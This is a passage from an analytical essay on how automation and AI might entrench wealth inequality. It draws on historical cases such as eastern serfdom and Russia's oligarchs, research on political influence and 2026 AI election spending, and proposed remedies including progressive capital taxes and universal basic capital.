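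Brenner argued that the initial difference was large, because it had taken generations to develop. The east also had fewer people and towns, and its rulers gave nobles wide powers over their peasants. The harshest serfdom came 150 years or more after the plague, when western Europe was buying eastern grain and forced labour had become more profitable. The labour shortage may also have differed between east and west. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used pollen from 261 sites to estimate how much land people had farmed, and found little sign of a decline in Poland.

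The comparison is good evidence that similar shocks can free workers in one place and bind them in another, but it provides little evidence that a slight advantage determined the outcome. It also fits automation poorly, because landlords everywhere still wanted peasants' work. A closer parallel may be the English landlords who later converted fields to sheep pasture, which needed few workers, and evicted tenants who were legally free but had no secure right to the land.

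### How early winners blocked reform after communism

*Winners Take All* (Hellman, 1998) found that after communism fell in Europe, the main resistance to market reforms came from people who had already gained from them. Many economists had feared that voters would turn against the reforms, which cause unemployment and higher prices before they bring benefits.

Half-finished reforms created ways to get rich. If a government freed foreign trade but kept energy cheap at home, managers of state firms could buy oil at the low domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price. Freeing domestic prices would have ended this profit, so the managers wanted reform to stop where it was, though they had no wish to bring communism back.

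Imagine a half-reformed economy that produces 100 units a year, of which the early winners receive 30. Full reform would raise output to 150 but cut the winners' share to 15 per cent, or 22.5 units. They would lose 7.5 units, while everyone else would gain 57.5 in total. The winners might still block the reform, because they are few and rich, and they know exactly what they would lose.

Hellman divided the countries that had avoided war into groups based on how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. The table gives the average for each group.

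| Extent of reform | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Fall in output, 1989 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

Inequality rose most and output fell most in countries that had completed only part of their transition. In Russia, the Gini coefficient doubled and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

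Among the postcommunist countries, economic reform went furthest where voters could most easily remove the government. By the end of 1995, countries in the two most reformed groups had changed leaders just over three and a half times on average, compared with once or less in the other two groups. Political rights and economic reform had a correlation of 0.78. Voters in Poland and Hungary voted out reforming governments, but the governments that replaced them reversed almost none of the reforms. Hellman concludes that the best way to restrain the winners was to let the losers take part in politics.

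He accepts that such comparisons cannot establish cause. Countries near western Europe may have become both more democratic and more market-oriented because they hoped to join the European Union. His data also cover only the first few years, so they are better evidence that winners can delay reform than that they can block it forever. Many of these winners also began with far more than a slight lead, since they had run state firms or held office under communism.

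### Russia's vouchers and oligarchs

Russia tried to give its citizens an equal start when it privatised state firms. From 1992, almost everyone, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in those firms. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that failed. At the prices buyers paid, all of Russian industry was worth only about $12 billion. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own firms on favourable terms, and by 1994 they together held about two thirds of the average privatised firm. Managers often bought the workers' shares or controlled how the workers voted.

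The state had kept large stakes in the most valuable oil and metal companies. In 1995 it borrowed from a few banks and gave them some of these shares as security. When it failed to repay, the banks could sell the shares, and they usually sold them to companies they were connected to. Some banks had also run the auctions they bid in.

| Company | Stake | Approximate loan | Main figures behind the winning bid |
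|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | $170 million | Vladimir Potanin |
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | $159 million | Mikhail Khodorkovsky |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | $100 million | Boris Berezovsky and Roman Abramovich |

Ten years later, the state gas company Gazprom paid about $13 billion for 73 per cent of Sibneft, roughly 90 times as much per percentage point. Higher oil prices and better management explain part of the increase. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in 2010 that the auctions account for only a small part of the rise in wealth inequality, and that Soviet-era managers gained more from them than the new bankers did. Ownership still became very concentrated. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated that 22 private owners controlled about 40 per cent of Russian industry by 2003.

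The auctions also gave the bankers a reason to keep President Boris Yeltsin in office. They could not sell the shares until after the 1996 election, and a Communist president might have cancelled the deals. Yeltsin began that year with single-digit support in the polls, but the bankers helped pay for his campaign, their television channels backed him, and he won. Potanin then became a deputy prime minister. The political scientist Frye describes a similar pattern across the region, in which the winners from reform had strong reasons to seek more power for presidents.

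A powerful president could also turn against them. Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin in 2000, let most oligarchs keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Berezovsky and another media owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, lost their television channels and left the country. In 2003, police arrested Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and the state oil company Rosneft acquired most of Yukos's production.

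Money had given the oligarchs influence over a weak state, but they never controlled its police, courts or army. Their defeat is a real case of the confiscation Borretti imagines, and it did little for equality. Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated in 2017 that the top tenth's share of Russian income had risen from less than 25 per cent in 1990 to more than 45 per cent by 1996. By their estimate, it was still about as high two decades later, although the oligarchs who had first profited from this extreme inequality had lost their political power.

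### How much influence the rich have in democracies

In established democracies, the rich would more plausibly gain influence through many small advantages. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about possible changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. They measured support for each change at different income levels and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Changes that four fifths of affluent people supported had about a 45 per cent chance of being adopted, compared with 18 per cent for those that only one fifth supported. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views made almost no difference.

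Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the views of people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, which makes it very hard to tell whom the government is following. People at the 90th percentile are also not very rich, so the data cannot be used to measure how much influence billionaires have. A family at that level had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

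An earlier paper, Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where the two groups disagreed, policy ended up about where it would if the government served the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens objected that this would be "democracy by coincidence", since people who get their way only because richer people agree with them have no influence of their own. The distinction could matter a lot during automation. A couple who both teach and a family on the median income share many interests because both depend on wages, but people who lived off income from machines would have less in common with that family.

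Gilens had also tried to separate the influence of rich and poor by studying only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns tested this method on simulated data in which the two groups had equal influence. The method still gave the rich a score of 0.49 and the poor −0.01, almost the same as in the real data (0.46 and 0.02). When only these proposals are included, any proposal with very little support among the poor must be one the rich like better. Proposals the rich like better pass more often, perhaps for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and this hides the effect of the poor's support.

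Enns does not conclude that influence is equal. When he corrected the method and simulated a government that followed only the affluent, the poor still appeared to have influence because the two groups' views are so similar. The real data also show that, among proposals with the same support from the affluent, the odds of adoption were about twice as high when the poor liked a proposal less than when they liked it more. This pattern is unexplained.

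Enns doubts that this benefits the affluent, because it also applies to proposals that most of them oppose. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discusses the paper with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026), thinks this sounds close to what people already meant by unequal influence. Both expect influence to rise steeply between the 90th percentile and the very top.

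*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared public opinion on about 3,000 proposals in 30 European countries with what governments had done five years later. On average, the outcome matched the wishes of 57.1 per cent of people in the richest fifth, 55.1 per cent in the middle three fifths and 53.7 per cent in the poorest fifth. The match was closer for the rich than for the poor in 92 per cent of years. These figures measure agreement and do not establish influence. For example, the poor were slightly more in favour of change, so outcomes would match their wishes less often wherever governments tended to leave policy unchanged.

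Inequality can also last because voters care more about other things than about reducing it. The political scientist Andrew Taylor, interviewed in *Political inequality isn't responsible for economic inequality* (Grossmann, 2026), finds that poor Americans do not make redistribution a priority and mostly want their representatives to bring money to the district and help constituents with their problems.

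### What a slight edge can do when it repeats

Persson and Sundell suggest that small differences in who gets their way can add up to a large effect on policy. If a rich group and another group want opposite things on every question, and the rich win 51.7 per cent of the time, the gap between their success rates is 3.4 percentage points, as in Europe. If each win also raises the winners' wealth by 1 per cent relative to the losers', then after 100 decisions this edge would raise the rich group's relative wealth by about 3 per cent, while luck would typically move it by about 10 per cent in either direction. After 1,000 decisions, the edge would raise it by about 40 per cent.

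The European data contain about 100 proposals per country over almost 40 years, and many have little to do with wealth. At that rate, a constant advantage of this size would take centuries to produce severe inequality.

The political advantage of the rich would matter much more if it grew as they got richer. Persson and Sundell found no sign that the political gap was wider when incomes were more unequal, or that it varied with campaign-finance rules, union membership or turnout. This is evidence against a strong feedback between wealth and power, but the estimate is imprecise enough that a large rise in the Gini coefficient, of 0.1, could still widen the gap by about 2 percentage points.

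Decisions that are hard to reverse could entrench the rich even if they had no advantage over their opponents. If each attempt to win a permanent tax exemption had only a 5 per cent chance of success, they would have a 64 per cent chance of getting one within 20 attempts. Their opponents would have to win every time to prevent it. The early winners in Hellman's study had the easier task, since they only needed to block change.

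### AI money in the 2026 elections

The US elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies and their investors could turn wealth into political power. The companies and investors worked mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

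The industry split its support between two networks rather than acting as a single class. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

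The networks then became much more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and job losses. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

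Overall win rates are a poor guide to what such money achieves. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examines Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White counted both industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided.

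The money may have had some effect even in these defeats, since donors often spend most on candidates who are in trouble. Spending on safe seats can also win goodwill from people who will soon be writing laws, and White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it. The industry could afford to spend far more. After its first day of trading, Anthropic alone was worth about 22,000 times the AI groups' total spending. But more spending may not bring more power if voters punish candidates for accepting help from AI companies.

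Voters also opposed the industry directly. On 3 November, they favoured restrictions or bans in all but one of 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and several others banned all data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

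The votes are strong evidence that wealthy companies can still lose when an issue is visible and the burdens fall on people nearby. They are weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because such questions tend to reach the ballot in places with organised opposition, and some in Illinois were only advisory. A company that loses in one town can build in another. Limits on construction also don't change who owns existing data centres, including more than 200 in Ohio, and may even raise those owners' profits by making new ones harder to build.

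## How bad the outcome could be, and for whom

The same concentration of wealth could leave some people comfortable and others destitute, because they have unequal political power. Voters in Ohio could keep data centres out of their towns, but people in Kenya or Peru have no vote on how the United States taxes the companies that own data centres.

A small early lead could be enough to cause the first two harms in the table, but the others would also require a failure of politics, generosity or judgement.

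| Harm | Could a small early lead be enough? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Great inequality above a high living standard | Yes, if reinforcing feedback enlarges the lead | Governments redistribute little |
| No social mobility | Yes, even if the lead never grows | Nobody can catch up by working, saving more or founding a company |
| No say in collective decisions | No | Voters lose control of their government, or their government loses its influence |
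| Deprivation | No | People lose their wages, and no state or donor supports them |
| Lasting misuse of humanity's resources | No | A narrow group keeps control and uses it badly |

### What 1 per cent of the largest fortunes could pay for

L Rudolf L calculates that 1 per cent of American billionaires' wealth could give everyone on Earth $500,000 after growing roughly 70,000-fold, or 16 doublings. This is a good argument that mass poverty would be easy to prevent. American billionaires have since become richer. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) puts the world's billionaire wealth at $19.7 trillion, about 44 per cent of it in the United States. One per cent of the American part is about $87 billion, or slightly more than $10 for each person alive, so that sum would now have to grow about 48,000-fold, or 15.5 doublings.

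If fortunes doubled every six months, this would take about eight years. Billionaire wealth has doubled roughly every eight years since 2017, according to UBS, and at that pace it would take about 120 years. At 3 per cent annual growth, it would take more than 360 years.

Preventing the worst poverty would cost much less. Paying the poorest billion people $1,000 each a year would cost $1 trillion a year. American billionaires could cover this by giving 1 per cent of their wealth every year once that wealth had doubled about three and a half times, which would take just under 30 years at the recent pace. But people who lost their wages early in the transition would need help sooner.

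Growth can make up for very small donations, but not for a complete refusal to give. If billionaires gave 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, reaching the $500,000 would take fewer than seven extra doublings. A single donor could also make a large difference. Elon Musk's wealth briefly passed $1 trillion in 2026, according to ABC News' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026), and a tenth of that is more than 1 per cent of all American billionaires' wealth. Alexander notes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and tells readers that their worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

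However, a pledge does not bind the donor's heirs, and concern for distant strangers may be a habit of present-day culture that would not survive such large changes. The essay *on owning galaxies* objects that property rights might not survive either, in which case the donors could lose their fortunes.

Rising prices could also reduce what the gift can buy. Machines can make more houses and solar panels but not more land. If land prices rose as fast as the fortunes, each person's $500,000 would buy only as much land as $10 buys now, which is about 46 square metres at the price Trammell and Patel give for pasture in Montana.

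Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain why so much of the gain might go to landowners. In their model, machines replace workers perfectly, but production also needs natural resources. In the long run, savers' patience sets the return on machines, and wages cannot rise above the cost of a machine that does the same work, so all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. If Trammell and Patel are right that this is a long way off, the gift might become affordable before then.

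### A richer, static Norway

In L Rudolf L's best case, everyone lives very well on income that machines produce, much as Norwegians benefit from oil. He compares this world to "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". People there might live forever but would have little chance of changing their position.

Founding a company would no longer help people rise, and AI would do better science than any human newcomer. L Rudolf L expects politics to change least, since most voters probably want a human to represent them. Outside politics, people would compete for status mainly among those they knew. A family might be powerful because an uncle had worked at OpenAI, as a noble family might once have owed its position to an ancestor who fought in a famous battle.

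Mobility could end even if gaps between people never widened. Few people would call it a disaster if the richer half of a country were permanently 10 per cent richer than the other half, but fortunes are already very unequal, so the loss of mobility would matter much more.

Alexander argues that people would lose the chance to change the world along with the chance to become rich, because anyone who could change the world could get paid to do it, or not to do it. He overlooks influence that people cannot legally sell, such as a vote, which citizens of a static Norway with real elections would still have.

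L Rudolf L later added that a static society might also decay. The longer any social order lasts, the better people become at exploiting its rules. In the past, a society where this went too far eventually collapsed or lost a war, and a new order replaced it. An AI-run economy might prevent the collapse and let the decay continue. He admits he has no general theory of why the dynamism that comes from such replacement matters.

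### Why cheap labour may stop helping poor countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and methods raised their output quickly. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that labour-replacing AI could stop or reverse this catch-up, because a company that needs no workers gains nothing by building its factory where wages are low. Trammell and Patel infer that countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

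Some countries could even become poorer than they are now. Korinek and Stiglitz model a poor country that sells labour-intensive goods, such as textiles, to countries that own capital. World output is

$$Y=K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *α* is the capital share and automation raises it. If capital is twice as plentiful as labour, in the model's units, raising *α* from 0.3 to 0.4 increases world output by about 7 per cent but lowers wages by 8 per cent. A country that sells only labour loses 8 per cent of its income. If capital is ten times as plentiful, the same change raises output by 26 per cent and wages by 8 per cent.

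Workers might recover as capital accumulates, unless natural resources are scarce or machines replace workers completely. In the meantime, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A national government could tax its own winners to fund this, but no institution can tax American machine owners to support garment workers in Bangladesh.

Natural resources are unlikely to replace cheap labour as a way for poor countries to catch up. They now account for 5 per cent of world income, and Trammell and Patel think that even if the poorest countries owned all of them, those countries' share of world income would probably not exceed that figure for a long time, if ever. Foreigners also own much of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's. Oil has helped the Gulf states attract American data centres, but Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reduce the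 world's need for some resources and impoverish the countries that export them.

Even a small share of world output could be worth a lot. If output grew a hundredfold, 5 per cent of it would be five times everything the world produces today. Any later rise in that share would help poor countries only if they still owned their land.

### Countries without frontier AI

Rich countries could fall behind too. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Leicht counts 193 countries that have no company building the most advanced AI. Americans who lose their jobs can at least vote for a government that taxes and regulates such companies, while people in other countries depend on access that the United States can withdraw. Anthropic initially gave no firms or governments outside the country access to its Mythos model, and US export controls later effectively cut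 off global access to Claude Fable 5.

Leicht expects these countries to keep growing richer and healthier, but more slowly than the leaders. If two countries start with equal incomes and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent, after 50 years the slower country will be 2.7 times as rich as before. The faster one will be about 44 times as rich as the slower one. Sytsma's model of rival blocs shows how such a gap could widen. People in the slower country could live well by today's standards and still have almost no influence over what the faster one did.

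Cheap, widely available models could prevent this. If the leading economies doubled their output every year and other countries copied them six months later, the followers' output would stay about 29 per cent lower. Leicht doubts that the delay would stay so short, because computing power is becoming more expensive and Chinese firms seem to be giving up on open releases. He adds that in cyber defence or financial trading, a good model still loses to a better one. This is a serious problem in those fields, but a model does not get worse at diagnosing disease when a rival releases a better one.

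Cheap access might not protect a country's income, either. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, considers an accounting firm that replaces local staff with a foreign AI agent. Its customers are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. The country must pay for the agents with goods it can sell on world markets. If only local services use agents, then

$$\text{national income}=\frac{\text{output of tradable goods}}{\gamma_T+\gamma_N\mu}$$

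where *γ<sub>T</sub>* and *γ<sub>N</sub>* are the fractions of spending that go to tradable goods and local services, and *μ* is the fraction of local services' revenue that goes to foreign agents. Suppose a country produces 30 units of tradable goods and spends 30 per cent of its income on such goods and 40 per cent on local services. Its income is 100 units without agents. If a fifth of local services' revenue goes abroad, income falls to about 79. People can still buy as much as before if those services become about 45 per cent cheaper and other prices stay the same.

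How far prices fall depends on who keeps the savings. Using Brazil's national accounts, Levy Yeyati finds that if foreign suppliers' bargaining share is above about 15 per cent, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's real output, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 per cent, because agents also help them sell more abroad. These results apply once wages have fallen to the lowest level people will accept, and Levy Yeyati has no data on suppliers' actual bargaining shares.

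Freely available models would help by giving buyers an alternative. But if a country stopped training its own accountants, going back to human accounting would cost more, and foreign suppliers could charge more when contracts came up for renewal.

### Whether inequality matters when everyone has enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same amount. Derek Parfit challenged egalitarians to say who would benefit if a government increased equality by making the rich poorer without helping anyone else.

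Under the common assumption that each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, inequality still does harm in a rich world. Suppose one person has 1 unit of income and another has 99. If they split the total equally, the first gains the equivalent of 5.6 doublings and the second loses about one. The net gain is the same if both start 70,000 times richer. Economists often conclude that inequality would matter little in a rich world because an extra dollar means less to a rich person, but that follows only if well-being eventually levels off, so that even further doublings add almost nothing.

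People also care about their relative standing. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in a world of plenty, the rich might have little left to buy except prestige goods such as old artefacts and land on Earth, and that this inequality would not be very harmful. The economist Fred Hirsch took such goods more seriously in 1976, because growth cannot give everyone the best view or the highest rank. Many people could ignore a rare painting but might care a great deal if the rich owned every home near their family.

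Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit object to domination, which means being subject to someone who could interfere with you whenever they liked. A slave is dominated even if the master is kind. By this standard, a generous payment from a trillionaire who could stop it at any time is much worse than the same payment from a government that voters can remove.

Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which billionaires rule separate planets and compete to attract subjects by offering better living conditions. This competition would protect people who could afford to leave, as long as rulers wanted subjects. But rulers whose machines did all the work might not compete very hard for subjects.

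### When a few people decide how to use everything

The worst outcome could occur even if everyone lived comfortably. A small group might control most of what humanity could ever use, including other star systems, and waste it or use it cruelly. AI could help such a group stay in power for a very long time, but for the worst outcome to occur, the group would also have to choose badly and refuse to learn from its mistakes.

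Equality among the people who settle the galaxy would not rule out a bad outcome. Astral Codex Ten points out that about 3,000 billionaires could not fill a galaxy of 400 billion stars by themselves. If they excluded everyone else, they might populate it with their own descendants, who could treat one another well and be almost equally rich. The Gini coefficient would be low, even though a few founders had decided who would exist and in what kind of societies.

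Spreading control among many groups could make it more likely that someone uses resources well, even if it did not improve the average decision. If each group has a 30 per cent chance of using resources well, dividing resources equally among 100 groups still means that 30 per cent are used well on average. But if the groups choose independently, at least some will almost certainly choose well. The others could then copy them if they were still free to change course.

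## Whether and when the distribution can be corrected

A government could correct the distribution by changing what each class owns at the start, how fast the winners' wealth grows, or how much political power that wealth brings. Most proposals affect one of these far more than the others, so even a drastic policy may do little about a lead that keeps growing.

### Why a single transfer wears off

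In the opening example, the shareholders' wealth grows by 7 per cent a year and the homeowners' by 5, and the shareholders own 87 per cent of the country's wealth after a century. Suppose the government then divided this wealth equally between the two groups. If each group went back to its old investments, the shareholders would own 87 per cent again a century later. An annual tax of about 1.9 per cent on the shareholders' wealth would stop their share from rising, even if none of the revenue reached the homeowners.

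A transfer's effect lasts longer if it changes what people own. If the homeowners received company shares and kept them, both groups would earn the same return. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) therefore argues that people should be unable to sell or accumulate shares that they receive in this way. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply, which shows the risk of allowing sales. But differences in saving could still reopen the gap. In the earlier example, two people earn a 100 per cent return and save 60 and 50 per cent of their income. Even if they started with equal wealth, the higher saver would be about 20 times as rich after 30 years of continuous compounding.

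A flat tax on consumption also mainly changes the starting distribution. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that it has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the tax doubles all prices, a fortune of $10 million buys only what $5 million bought before, whenever its owner spends it. The owner gains nothing by spending sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage saving. For the same reason, it doesn't slow the growth of a fortune whose owner keeps reinvesting. Trammell and Patel conclude that if large investors earn higher returns, capital would eventually become completely concentrated despite such a tax.

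### Slowing the largest fortunes

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth. It reduces the richest people's after-tax returns the most, so it acts directly on the difference in growth rates. Similarly, redistribution in the yard-sale model prevents an oligarchy only if it is at least as strong as the advantage that wealth brings.

A progressive consumption tax would be roughly equivalent if people eventually spent everything they invested. But the rich might delay their spending until a government cut the rate, and they would control the capital in the meantime. Trammell and Patel see spreading that control as the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. If only incomes mattered, the state might as well own everything and share the proceeds equally.

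One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. But it collects nothing until someone dies, and a fortune that grew by 20 per cent a year would be about 56,000 times as large after 60 years.

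Another option is to make rich people spend more, as American law does with charitable foundations. If everyone had to spend at least half of their income, the person who saves 60 per cent would have to cut that to 50 per cent, the same as the other person, and the ratio between their fortunes would stop growing. The rule amounts to a 100 per cent tax on saving above the limit. Some owners would probably get round it by "spending" on things that are really investments, such as research. Trammell and Patel add that the state might also have to stop poorer people from spending the assets they and their heirs would live on.

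Governments could also narrow the gap in returns by raising small savers' returns. They could make it easier for fast-growing firms to go public, or let banks invest deposits more freely, although taxpayers would then insure riskier banks.

### How quickly capital could leave

The main obstacle to taxing capital is that its owners can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing machines where they are but makes all new investments in the other country. The low-tax country then has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the annual return is 5 per cent, and within a year if it is 100 per cent.

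If each country starts with 100 units, the total has to grow from 200 to 300 before the low-tax country has twice as much. Rapid depreciation can speed up this shift as much as high returns do. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips, which run most AI, lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If the investor's total grows by only 5 per cent a year but all replacement chips go to the low-tax country, then after one year the high-tax country has 70 units and the low-tax country has 140. A tax on AI chips could therefore drive them away quickly even at today's returns, although the buildings and power lines would stay behind.

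Full automation would make other kinds of capital more mobile too. A factory that needed no skilled workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

Evidence from existing wealth taxes is less alarming. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses research that found each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 per cent. But that research measures how many people move, and people care much more about where they live than about where they keep their capital.

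A country could tax its residents on capital they hold anywhere, if other countries helped it find that capital. In 2010 the United States forced Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers. The threat worked because the American economy was much larger than Switzerland's. Trammell and Patel warn that a tax haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so they think a capital tax would need strong international agreement.

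Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, and if a tax took more than a piece of land could earn, nobody would want to own it.

Countries that import AI have a different problem, because the owners they most need to tax live abroad. Wossnig simulates a country like Britain and assumes that foreign AI companies collect licence fees worth about 13 per cent of its output. A tax on residents' wealth misses these fees, and so does corporation tax, because local firms deduct them as costs. In the simulation, a 10 per cent levy on AI revenue raises 3.7 per cent of output. A broader set of taxes raises 7.6 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent if the companies can easily record their income in another country. Such levies also risk American retaliation, and Canada has already repealed its digital services tax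 under that pressure.

### Which taxes would still raise money

Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes could fund a government as automation advances. Taxes on wages would fail first. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

where *α* is the capital share and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is half of output when capital earns a third of income, but less than 10 per cent of output when capital earns 90 per cent.

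Governments would then rely mainly on consumption taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing the normal return on capital, the minimum return investors need to invest. Profits above that level, such as monopoly profits, are a better target because taxing them heavily need not discourage investment, but they are hard to tell apart from rewards for taking risks. If evasion or other practical problems limited consumption taxes, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on normal returns.

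Consumption taxes could also fail if AI systems, or a few owners with nothing left they wanted to buy, reinvested almost everything. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. Under another plausible assumption about how people value future consumption, the best tax is about 11 per cent.

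Trammell and Patel would tax the capital of the rich much earlier than Korinek and Lockwood would, partly because Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes by how much people can consume. In their model, an owner who holds a trillion dollars and spends little of it harms nobody. But if such an owner can buy political influence, a government that waits until capital is highly concentrated may no longer be able to tax it.

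### Who would control the machines

Governments must also decide what to give people. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the machines that produce everyone's income.

| Policy | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, within the law |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
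| Universal basic capital | Their own income-producing assets | Citizens, as shareholders |

With a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them, and a company might escape those taxes and rules by moving abroad. A public fund that owned shares in the company would still receive dividends after the move. Under universal basic capital, citizens would own shares themselves and receive the dividends without depending on the state to pass them on. But a public fund that voted as one large shareholder might influence companies more than millions of citizens who seldom voted their shares.

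Two policies can produce the same incomes but very different ownership. Suppose capital earns all income and its ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.95. A 50 per cent tax on capital income, with the revenue divided equally, would lower the income Gini to 0.475. Taking half of everyone's capital and dividing it equally would have the same effect on incomes, but it would also lower the ownership Gini to 0.475, which the tax would leave unchanged. Growiec and colleagues find that universal basic capital is the only policy in their survey that directly changes ownership.

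The case for cash is that people can choose for themselves. Someone who worried about losing the payments could buy voting shares or a family farm, while someone who trusted the state could spend everything. Trammell and Ho give three reasons this might go wrong. People used to living on wages may save too little. A large fund can invest more cheaply than an individual and gain access to private firms. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from domination by a few owners, but each buyer has little reason to pay for other people's protection. The last reason is the most relevant to lasting inequality, because it would apply even if everyone invested wisely.

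Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen a switch that could shut down particular machines. This would restore something like the power to strike, but they acknowledge that building such switches into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky.

### What simulations show about delay

Wossnig tests delay directly by simulating 2,000 households for 600 periods, with some persistently earning higher returns than others. In each period, poorer newcomers replace a small fraction of households, which keeps wealth from concentrating without limit. With no government, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63. A 2 per cent wealth tax lowers it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58. Wossnig warns that the wealth tax would achieve less in reality, partly because the simulated state can take over shares without affecting their price.

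Wossnig then introduced the same tax at later and later dates and compared inequality at the end of each simulation. Later taxes left more inequality, and the extra inequality grew more than proportionally with the delay. Wossnig calls this hysteresis, meaning that past concentration makes inequality harder to reverse.

The result is weaker evidence for hysteresis than it looks, because a late tax has less time to work before the simulation ends. In a 100-year simulation, a tax that halves an otherwise constant gap every 20 years would leave about 3 per cent of the gap if it started immediately, 12.5 per cent if it started in year 40, and half if it started in year 80. The penalty grows faster than the delay here too, although this example has no hysteresis and even the latest tax would eventually remove nearly all of the gap. A better test would run the simulation for equally long after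 each tax began.

Growiec and colleagues compare policies when AI is only a tool, when it can do some essential tasks alone, and when it can do all of them, but they do not simulate delaying a policy. They also assume that, without new policies, ownership of each kind of asset stays as unequal as before, so their framework cannot show whether a lead grows.

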